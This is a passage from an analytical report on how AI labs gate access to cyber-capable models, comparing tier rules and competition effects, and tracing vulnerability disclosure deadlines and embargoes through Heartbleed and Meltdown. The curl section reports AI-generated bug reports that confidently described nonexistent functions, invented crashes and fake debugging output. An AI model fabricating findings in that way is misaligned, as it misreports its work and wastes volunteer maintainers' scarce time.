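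The tiers are part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, which also offers $1 billion of subsidized use over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others. In a related project, Patch the Planet, experts check the models' findings and test patches before maintainers see them. Maintainers have accepted 458 patches out of 1,885 findings in 65 projects, or about 24%, compared with 12% for the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported. The comparison is rough because the two companies count differently, but a tested patch is presumably easier for a volunteer to handle than a report.

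### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the rebuilt program on October 6. Until then, members had a single level of access, with fewer refusals on the Opus and Sonnet models. The program now has tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, so approval removes safeguards from a model that anyone can already use. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

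Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
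| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Attackers have a reason to steal verified accounts, so each tier has security requirements. For Defense Access, an organization must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes its programs use to call the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, staff will need login credentials that a fake website cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

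An identity check doesn't show what someone will do with the model, so Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. With Mythos, the default retention period is 30 days. This is awkward for security firms, whose data may describe flaws that their clients haven't fixed. Organizations that already had an exemption can keep it, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud accounts they control.

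The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave five grounds on which it might turn an organization away:

- The organization's main business is not defense.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organization is or what it does.
- The organization works in a place where the law is a concern, where someone might divert the capabilities, or where someone might compel it to give up its access.
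- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- It does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for, which in the case of Specialized Access include a review involving the US government.

Most of these are sensible. The third is the hardest on applicants because it depends on their location rather than anything they have done. Anthropic also didn't name the places it meant. By December, Anthropic had removed the list from the page, so a rejected applicant now has less information.

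Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to be able to act quickly when someone appears to be using an account for an attack. But Anthropic decides both whether a violation occurred and what the penalty is, and a firm that had built its business on Mythos would have no outside body to appeal to.

### Serving customers

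Approval in either program covers security work on an organization's own systems. The organization needs a further approval to use the model to serve customers. This requirement matters for competition because many applicants are security companies whose whole business is serving customers.

Anthropic divides this work into three kinds. In a managed service, the security firm's staff run the model and the customer gets only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Anthropic has accepted applications for these since October. In a constrained product, customers use something built on the model, such as a scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing these in October, but it now accepts applications for products that need only Defense Access. In an unconstrained product, customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic still doesn't accept applications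 for these. A firm must get approval for each service or product, and Anthropic can remove it from the program if it serves customers without approval.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind these categories. A malicious user can do much less harm if they receive only a patch than if they can talk to the model directly and try to steer it towards an attack.

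That is a good argument, but it applies equally to Anthropic's own scanner. Claude Security examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and the customer can't prompt the model that does the scanning. It is effectively a constrained product, though it isn't called one. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security on August 21 and said that partners' products would get the model "soon". On October 6, firms in the verification program still couldn't apply to sell their own scanners, so Anthropic's product led theirs by more than six weeks. Partners that Anthropic chose to work with directly may have waited less.

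Anthropic may have started with Claude Security because it already knew how the product worked and could watch how people used it, whereas it would have to inspect an outsider's scanner first. But a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would also have started with its own product, so the delay for outsiders is weak evidence either way. Anthropic also asks applicants what their product does, who uses it and how, which is useful information for a competitor. It could reduce this concern by separating the people who review applications from those who build and sell Claude Security.

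OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access, embed it in a product or extend it to customers. Firms that want to do so must go through a separate partner program, and OpenAI warns that expressing interest guarantees neither a place nor access to a model. Pipeline lists Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the partners, which can use Blue or Red models in their products and services. OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* invites firms to "build, co-sell, and deliver" security products with it. But OpenAI also has its own tools in this market, including Codex Security, and Forlini reported in September that the company was concentrating on selling security products to large companies. OpenAI may therefore be a partner's supplier, sales partner and competitor.

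### Three applicants

A large bank would find most of this easy. Its security staff could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and expect an answer in two days. To get access for its red team, the employees who attack the bank's systems to test them, it would have to prove that it has a security program, which it could do with the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report. It would also need to name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and give some evidence of skill, such as a professional certificate.

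Specialized Access, the top tier, is harder to get. Anthropic lists interbank transfer systems as an example of what the tier is for, but the bank would still have to explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Members of Glasswing, such as JPMorganChase, move into the tier without a new review for current models. Two similar banks can therefore face different requirements because Anthropic picked one of them for Glasswing in April, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

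Suppose a two-person firm does penetration tests for local businesses and needs Red Team Access. The simplest route is to supply one of four proofs in the firm's own name. The easiest is probably a recent CVE credit, which a firm can earn by finding and reporting one flaw. Otherwise the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, a client reference or test report from the past 12 months, and two testers with certificates in offensive security, so both people would need a certificate.

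Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews. The firm must then apply again to work for clients, which takes about another week. This is a lot of paperwork for two people. A competent firm could get through it without being large or well known, but not if it opened six months ago and has none of the four proofs.

OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not use Daybreak in "customer-facing workflows". A paid test for a client could fall under either rule. The firm would be safer applying to the partner program, where it would compete for attention with Accenture and IBM.

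The third applicant is an independent researcher in a poorer country who looks for flaws in open-source software. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access. They need a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie taken with a phone, and a paid plan. Using Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual accounts in September. These requirements wouldn't trouble a researcher with a good salary, but somebody who lives on occasional bug bounties might give up. Anthropic might also hesitate because of the researcher's country, although it wrote that ground for refusal with organizations in mind.

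A researcher accepted by both companies gets more from Anthropic's program. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue keeps the normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. This reverses the impression from April, when OpenAI seemed open and Anthropic closed. A researcher refused by both can still download an open-weight model, but needs enough computing power to run it.

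### Verification compared with a closed list

| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's verification program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | How much harm an attack on the organization's code could do | Identity, risk, intended use, and ability to strengthen security more widely | Identity, type of work and security controls, with published lists of evidence |
| Speed | Second group joined after eight weeks | Automated identity checks for individuals, reviews for organizations | Two days to two weeks, or longer |
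| Reach | About 200 organizations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as an aim in April | Open to any applicant with a paid plan |
| If refused | No appeal described | No appeal described | Can reapply after seven days |

Anthropic's published lists are the clearest improvement on Glasswing, because applicants can see in advance what they need and outsiders can criticize the requirements. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in April, but the phrase "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" leaves it plenty of room for judgment. Reapplying helps someone who left out a document more than someone who thinks Anthropic misjudged them, since Anthropic will decide again.

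Firms that waited for the verification program got access to Mythos in October, which gave them a head start of about one month, compared with seven months for the original partners. In the meantime, they could have defended themselves using Opus with fewer restrictions or OpenAI's models. But if the reason for restricting a model is to give defenders a head start, most defenders got very little of one from Mythos.

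Neither design does much for a water company that has no staff to run the model. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also began sending engineers to help the people who protect critical infrastructure. Such a company could benefit more from that help than from access to the model at any tier.

### Are the labs choosing winners?

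In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Security companies, which for decades competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. The two labs help decide who gets that access, and they earn money from the customers they approve.

Some security companies advertise their access as an advantage. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reported that Check Point described itself as "one of a select group of security vendors" in OpenAI's partner program and therefore "uniquely positioned" to bring frontier AI to its customers. In May, MIND, which sells software to prevent leaks of confidential data, announced in a press release that it was the first company in its field to enter Anthropic's verification program (TechIntelPro, *MIND Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as First DLP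 Firm*, 2026). MIND's rivals could apply too, and being first would matter little once they were admitted. Check Point's advantage could last longer because OpenAI chooses its partners.

OpenAI answered this kind of criticism in April, before Axios made it. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it would rely on identity checks and other evidence of trust, automating the process over time. An identity check is more open than an invitation, because anybody with a passport can pass one, whatever the lab thinks of their business. Willison was unconvinced, because users still had to apply separately for OpenAI's best security tools, which didn't seem very different to him from Glasswing.

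Willison's objection has held up well. OpenAI's reply is sound for Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access, but those tiers don't determine which security companies succeed. Companies compete by selling products and by doing the advanced testing that requires the higher tiers. For both, the labs still choose who gets access, and they have their own products in the same market.

The labs have less power than the word "kingmaker" suggests, because there are two of them. A security company that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, and each lab has a reason to welcome a good customer that the other has refused. This protects established companies fairly well but new ones less, because a firm with no track record may struggle to satisfy either lab.

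## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its deadlines

People who found software flaws had to decide whom to tell long before AI developers had to decide who could use a model that finds such flaws. Most now follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which researchers and software companies settled on after years of argument over the simpler policies of secrecy and immediate publication.

### From secrecy to deadlines

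In the 1990s, many people who found software flaws reported them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passed each report to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and usually published nothing until the vendor had a patch. This kept the flaw from attackers who hadn't already found it. But a vendor had little reason to hurry if it knew nobody would publish the flaw before a patch was ready.

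Supporters of "full disclosure" immediately published the vulnerabilities they found, often with a working exploit, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This put pressure on vendors to act and let users protect themselves, but attackers also read the lists.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would now publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Some people thought this was still too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need that long. He also admitted that CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did.

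CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its 45-day deadline against both a shorter deadline and silence until a fix exists. Large organizations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter deadline wouldn't make them much faster. With no deadline, finders who see nothing happening often publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore also gives finders a reason to be patient.

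For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero therefore adopted a 90-day deadline.

### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that runs a phone's graphics chip. On day 0, the researcher privately sends the chip maker a technical description of the flaw. The chip maker reproduces the problem, writes a patch and sends it to the phone makers. They test it with their own software and ship an update, which the phones' owners eventually install.

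If the researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC, CERT/CC forwards the report to every affected vendor it can identify. On day 45 it publishes a note that credits the researcher and includes the vendor's side, even if the vendor disputes the problem. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a slow process, such as changing a technical standard.

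From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero used a policy called "90+30". If the vendor shipped a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. A vendor that needed up to 14 days beyond the deadline could get an extension. Project Zero now uses "Full 90", under which it always publishes on day 90. The table compares the default dates.

| Fix reaches users on | CERT/CC publishes on | Project Zero, "90+30" | Project Zero, "Full 90" |
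|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 45 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Day 47 | Day 45 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
| Day 90 | Day 45 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Day 100, with an extension | Day 45 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Never | Day 45 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Under the new policy, a vendor that needs the full 90 days to release a patch no longer gets an extra month for users to install it before publication. A vendor that patches on day 20 gets 70 days for installation instead of 30.

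In the phone example, the chip maker's patch may sit unused for months before a phone maker ships it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025, the team began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the filing date and the deadline, but no technical details. A phone maker can then ask the chip maker about the fix instead of waiting to be told.

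Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. An announcement that omits a vulnerability's severity may alarm customers unnecessarily, and Google competes with some of the vendors it names. Project Zero reduces this conflict of interest by applying the same deadlines to Google's own products and by keeping its reports from nearly everyone else at Google.

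### What the deadline does

A deadline limits how long a vendor can delay. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 Project Zero flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. Only the remaining 60 became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began shipping security updates twice as often. This is a big change from earlier waits of six months or more, though some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since companies were taking security more seriously in those years.

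Project Zero had also extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, so a vendor couldn't expect to get more time by asking.

One objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero used to answer that it made almost no difference, because a report normally covered only one link in the chain of flaws an attacker needs, and anyone skilled enough to turn it into a reliable attack could have found another flaw. That answer was reasonable when experts took weeks to write an exploit, but it is much weaker now that a model can write one in hours.

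When the deadline passes, the researcher publishes the report to everyone. The researcher's competitors, the vendor's competitors, small security firms and students all get the same report on the same day, without having to apply for it. The vendor gets the information first because only the vendor can write the patch, not because the researcher favors it over others.

### How long should a deadline be?

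*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between a public body that sets the deadline and a vendor that decides when to patch. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers bear most of the losses from attacks, so if left alone it usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the deadline, because customers suffer and complain more once attackers can read about an unpatched flaw.

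A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Let a patch on day t cost the vendor C/t, so that rushing is expensive, and let an unpublished flaw do expected harm h per day. The total cost to society is then

C/t + h × t,

which is lowest at t = √(C/h). If the vendor bears only a share s of the harm, its own cost is lowest at t = √(C/(s × h)), which is later. With C/h = 2,025 and s = 1/4, society would like the patch on day 45, but the vendor will ship it on day 90.

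Now suppose publication doubles the daily harm until the patch is out. A vendor facing publication will patch sooner, but no earlier than about day 64, because rushing further would cost it more than its share of the doubled harm. The last column gives the total cost, in units of one day's harm from an unpublished flaw.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Days public without a patch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
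| None | Day 90 | 0 | 113 |
| 75 days | Day 75 | 0 | 102 |
| 64 days | Day 64 | 0 | 96 |
| 45 days | Day 64 | 19 | 114 |
| 30 days | Day 64 | 34 | 129 |

The best deadline here is the shortest one the vendor will actually meet. A 45-day deadline is slightly worse than none, even though day 45 is the ideal date for the patch, because the vendor misses it and users spend 19 days exposed to a published flaw. If publication at least quadrupled the harm, the vendor would meet the 45-day deadline and society would get its ideal date. (The example assumes that everyone installs the patch immediately, which flatters every deadline in the table.)

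Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how vendors actually behaved, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, for example, disclosure would cut the expected wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. The data come from a time when open-source maintainers received far fewer reports, so the difference between open-source and closed-source vendors may no longer hold.

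### A seller that warns only its subscribers

By the early 2000s, the company iDefense was paying people for software flaws they had found and passing the information to its customers. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) examines whether society is better off with such a company or with a body like CERT/CC, which pays finders nothing and warns everyone.

Their model has an intermediary, a well-meaning finder, a hacker and a population of users whose software has one flaw. The intermediary sets a reward for the finder and a subscription fee p for users, and then the finder and the hacker decide how hard to search. If the hacker finds the flaw first, the hacker attacks all users. If the finder finds it first, the intermediary warns its subscribers in time for them to protect themselves.

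Users differ in how much they have to lose. A user of type θ loses θ² in an attack and subscribes if θ² × K is greater than p, where K is the probability that subscribing prevents an attack. Suppose for illustration that θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone above √(p/K) then subscribes, and the intermediary's subscription revenue is

p × (1 − √(p/K)).

Revenue peaks at p = 4K/9. At that price only a third of users subscribe. The other two thirds, who bear about 30% of the potential losses, get no warning. The intermediary could protect them at almost no extra cost, but it would have to lower the price for everyone.

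The intermediary's maximum revenue is 4K/27, so it earns more when K is higher. It can raise K by leaking the flaw after warning its subscribers, because the hacker can then attack all the outsiders, which makes a subscription more valuable. If the intermediary instead handles the flaw responsibly, outsiders suffer only if the hacker later finds it independently.

Because of this incentive, Kannan and Telang found that an unregulated seller almost always leaves society worse off than a CERT-type body. Banning leaks helps, but even then the seller serves society better than CERT only under certain conditions. If volunteers would have found the flaw often enough anyway, people pay for warnings they could have had for free. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone. Payment makes finders search harder, which discourages hackers because they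 are less likely to find the flaw first.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The seller has a monopoly, which Kannan and Telang justify by arguing that the firm with the most subscribers can spread the cost of buying flaws most widely. The seller also leaks whenever leaking is profitable, although a real company would risk its reputation and probably a lawsuit.

The model only partly fits the restricted release of AI, because its subscribers protect only themselves. That describes a bank using Mythos on its own network, or a security company using it for paying clients, fairly well. It doesn't fit Microsoft or the Linux Foundation well, because their patches protect everyone who installs them. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners largely for this reason, and it gave them credits, so price was not what kept others out. Another difference is that two labs sell access, and free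 open-weight models are available.

A milder version of the leak incentive does apply to a developer that sells security products. It earns more when outsiders are in greater danger, and how well it guards its public models affects that danger. This incentive is probably weak, since a developer whose own model caused a major attack would lose far more than it gained in security sales. The conclusion about volunteers may matter more, since defenders with public models might have found many of the same flaws anyway.

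### Shorter deadlines in 2026

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that its 90-day deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gave two main reasons: attackers with AI are more likely to find the same flaw during the waiting period, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding details for an extra 30 days after a fix gives users a false sense of secrecy.

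In the simplified model, this means that h, the daily harm, has risen. If h quadruples, the ideal patch date moves from day 45 to about day 22. But vendors have to be able to meet a shorter deadline. Those that Project Zero consulted warned that shortening it suddenly would expose users to unfixed flaws, delay fixes for worse flaws reported by others, and lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline. Shortening it in steps is a sensible response, although nobody yet knows whether vendors will be ready for a 30-day deadline by 2028.

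Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and to 45 for the rest. It reported that different searchers were increasingly finding the same flaws, but gave no figures.

Attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a severe one, so Silvanovich argues against setting deadlines by severity. But a severe flaw does more harm once found, so a shorter deadline for it makes sense in principle. In practice, Anthropic's split by severity depends on grades that Claude and maintainers often disagree about. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally uses the maintainer's grade. The same policy allows a 14-day extension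 for a maintainer who is making progress, and sets a seven-day target if attackers are already using the flaw.

Anthropic has not kept strictly to its own deadlines. About three weeks after its public dashboard opened, VulnCheck noticed that 10 findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Leniency towards overworked volunteers is understandable, but a deadline speeds people up only if they expect the finder to keep it. Project Zero, which has rarely made exceptions, has a much better record.

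The deadline also starts only when Anthropic sends a report. By November 2, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings as real, but Anthropic's dashboard showed only 1,862 reported to maintainers after this review. Anthropic may therefore have known of up to about 4,100 real flaws that the maintainers did not know about and no deadline covered, though duplicates and reports made by another route would lower that number. If attackers are finding the same flaws more often, this backlog may be a bigger problem than the difference between a 90-day and a 30-day deadline.

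OpenAI has no fixed deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default and usually requires the vendor's consent before publication. OpenAI can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. Google's researchers abandoned a similar system because vendors took too long. This approach is easier on a volunteer who needs more time, but OpenAI decides who has been diligent.

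Under OpenAI's policy, staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, bring in the relevant internal teams. Any company would want to do this, but it lets OpenAI protect itself before other users know there is a problem. Project Zero mostly avoids giving Google this head start by keeping its reports from the rest of the company.

### What maintainers face

In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's Daniel Stenberg recalled that the early AI reports were politely and confidently worded but made up. One described a nonexistent function, an invented crash and fake debugging output. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for finding flaws to discourage such reports.

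After that, the quality of the reports improved but the volume stayed high. Better reports are harder to deal with in some ways, because a maintainer can reject nonsense quickly but may need hours or days to assess a good report. Many reports describe real bugs that aren't security problems, since the models are better at finding mistakes than at judging whether an attacker could use them. Different people also run the same tools and report the same bug. Once Stenberg's team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

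Other projects have similar trouble. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that a Linux Foundation survey found large projects were worst affected and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Project Zero's human researchers are also adding to the load, because with AI they now find several flaws a week in programs where they used to find a few a year.

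The supply of vulnerabilities won't run out soon. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) writes that the developers of GNOME, a Linux desktop, mostly use programming languages in which simple mistakes have devastating consequences, and that they make such mistakes all the time.

In the simplified model, all this raises C, the cost of patching quickly. If C quadruples, the ideal patch date doubles from day 45 to day 90. For a small open-source project, overloaded maintainers could easily be a stronger reason to lengthen deadlines than faster attackers are to shorten them. Deadlines were designed to pressure companies that could hire more staff, and they can't do much to speed up a volunteer who already works every evening.

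Finders can lower C by doing more of the work themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Anthropic promises to include a candidate patch where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Stenberg's experience suggests that checking the findings is even more valuable than supplying a patch.

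### Sharing a flaw and sharing a capability

Restricted release has the same aim as responsible disclosure, which is to give defenders the first chance, and a developer might defend it as a continuation of that established practice. But restricted release gives an approved partner a general means of finding flaws, in other people's software as well as the partner's own, whereas a researcher reports a particular flaw to the party that can fix it.

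A researcher who finds a flaw in Firefox should obviously tell Mozilla, but nothing about Mythos Preview determined that JPMorganChase should get it before another bank, so Anthropic had to choose. Early access to a model also gives a longer-lasting advantage than early notice of a flaw. A vendor can't do much with a report after it has patched the flaw, but a partner can keep using the model to search other programs for flaws or to win customers.

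The restricted release also had no end date. In April, Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, once it had developed better safeguards. Anthropic alone would decide when it had met that condition. Information about the flaws that partners found could spread more freely than access to the model, especially after Anthropic loosened its rules, which The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes. An outsider could then receive a partner's findings, but still couldn't search its own code with Mythos Preview.

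Setting a fixed release date for models, as disclosure policies do for flaws, would be a mistake. Publishing a flaw endangers the users of one program, and the vendor can prevent most of the harm by patching in time, whereas releasing an unguarded model would endanger the users of every program, including those whose makers never had access. A developer could instead commit to a date by which it will either widen access or publish its reasons for waiting. This would put pressure on the developer, whose delay outsiders have no other way to limit. Anthropic widened access in June and again in October, but in April a company outside Glasswing could not know how long it would have to wait.

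## Advance notice for a few: Heartbleed, Meltdown and two cases from 2026

A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's product can usually tell only that company. But some flaws are in software or hardware that many companies build on, and each company has to ship its own fix. If one ships early, attackers can study its patch and attack the others' customers. The companies therefore agree on an embargo, a period in which a few informed parties keep the flaw secret while they prepare fixes. Somebody has to decide whom to include, and everyone else learns of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

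### An embargo list with written rules

Dozens of groups take the Linux kernel, add thousands of other open-source programs, and publish the result as a "distribution", such as Debian or Ubuntu. A flaw in a shared program affects most distributions. Someone who finds one can warn the distributions' security teams together through a private mailing list, linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* lists about 20 members, from volunteer projects like Arch and Slackware to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

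The membership criteria are public. According to a 2017 post on the oss-sec mailing list, a distribution had to be actively maintained, use a substantial amount of open-source software, and have users outside its own organization. It also had to have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. The reasoning was that early notice does little for users whose distribution is slow to fix flaws. Members' duties, according to a post on the same list, include helping to judge new applicants, tracking how long each embargo lasts, and publishing the averages.

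An embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. When it ends, the flaw must be posted to a public list immediately. Anyone who finds a flaw in the kernel has to tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix. That team works largely in public, so members worried on the oss-sec mailing list that attackers could infer a flaw from a public fix before distributions had shipped the fix.

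Applicants to the list are also judged in public, where they can read the reasons, whereas a company left out of Glasswing got no such explanation. In April 2014, the list's administrator admitted Amazon Linux but had doubts about Qlustar, a small distributor. He wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that Qlustar's request was reasonable but membership didn't seem likely to benefit its users significantly, and he asked whether anybody else was convinced. Roland (2014) replied for Qlustar, in *Request for linux-distros list membership*, that the reasoning was fair and the company might reapply once it met more of the criteria.

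### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt connections. A connected computer can send a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection still works. From 2012, OpenSSL had a flaw that let the sender claim the message was much longer than it was. The server then sent back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption key.

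Ben Grubb reconstructed who knew about this for the Sydney Morning Herald in *Heartbleed disclosure timeline* (2014). The dates are in US Pacific time.

| Date in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By March 21 | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw. Google writes a patch and starts fixing its own servers. |
| By March 31 | Cloudflare learns of the flaw and patches. |
| April 1 | Google tells the OpenSSL team, which plans to publish on April 9. |
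| April 2–3 | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the same flaw and tells Finland's cybersecurity agency. |
| April 4 | Akamai, which delivers web content for large companies, patches. |
| Late on April 6 | OpenSSL tells Red Hat, which offers details to other distributors. |
| Early on April 7 | SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux get the details. Ubuntu and Gentoo ask but get no answer in time. |
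| Later on April 7 | OpenSSL learns of the second discovery and publishes the patch two days early. |

Ubuntu and Gentoo got no answer because the Red Hat engineer handling the requests was asleep. The distributors, who deliver patches to most of the world's servers, had a few hours' notice at best, while Google had more than two weeks. Yahoo had no notice, and researchers soon showed that its mail servers leaked users' passwords. In Canada, an attacker took the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers before the tax agency closed its website.

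Grubb doesn't name the person who told Cloudflare, and Akamai said it heard from someone in the OpenSSL community. Telling these two companies early can reasonably be defended, because they carry so much traffic that two patches protected many people, and telling more companies might have caused a leak. But Google had a working patch on March 21 and waited 11 days to give it to OpenSSL's maintainers. That delay is hard to justify, especially since Codenomicon's discovery showed that others were close to finding the bug.

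Later that year, OpenSSL adopted a written policy. It promised advance notice mainly to groups that make operating systems and barred them from using it as a selling point, for example by telling customers that they had been safe a week before everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI could easily put the same rule in their access agreements. This would stop security firms from advertising their early access, as some did in 2026.

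### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. In 2017, several groups of researchers found that a malicious program could read these traces by measuring how quickly it got data from memory, and so work out other programs' secrets. On a cloud server, those secrets might include another customer's data. The researchers named the attacks Meltdown and Spectre.

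Google's Project Zero reported processor flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. It normally published after 90 days, but it made a rare exception, and the companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. By then, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were also preparing fixes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government.

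Smaller cloud companies such as DigitalOcean, Scaleway and Packet learned of the flaws from the news, and several of them opened a shared chat channel to exchange information. Among the operating-system projects, FreeBSD heard in late December, and OpenBSD received no advance notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, later complained that Intel had kept the big Linux companies apart, so that each began writing its own fixes, and had left out Debian. Even CERT/CC heard only on the day of publication. It first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed this to installing updates.

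The secret came out early because Linux developers discussed part of the fix in public. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, and were giving little explanation for it. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote to the kernel mailing list that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and his reasons suggested that the flaw involved the processor's guessing. The Register published the story on January 2, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

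Leaders of a House committee then wrote to seven companies to ask who had imposed the embargo and who had been left out. Intel replied that it hadn't told the government because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. That answer was weak, since governments run many computers and also need time to prepare. Google's parent company replied that it had left the decision about telling the government to the chipmakers. At a Senate hearing in July, senators asked why Chinese companies had heard about the flaws before American officials.

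The companies had a much better case for the embargo's length than for their choice of whom to include. Engineers had to redesign how operating systems separate their own memory from that of other programs, and a 90-day deadline would have exposed nearly everyone. Amazon said on January 3 that it had already protected almost all of its cloud servers. But even after seven months of secrecy, some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on January 22 the company told customers to stop installing them. With more testers, the companies might have caught this problem sooner.

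### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one of them, if a request uses up PHP's memory allowance while some internal data is only half-finished, PHP may treat that data as valid, which an attacker can use to corrupt memory.

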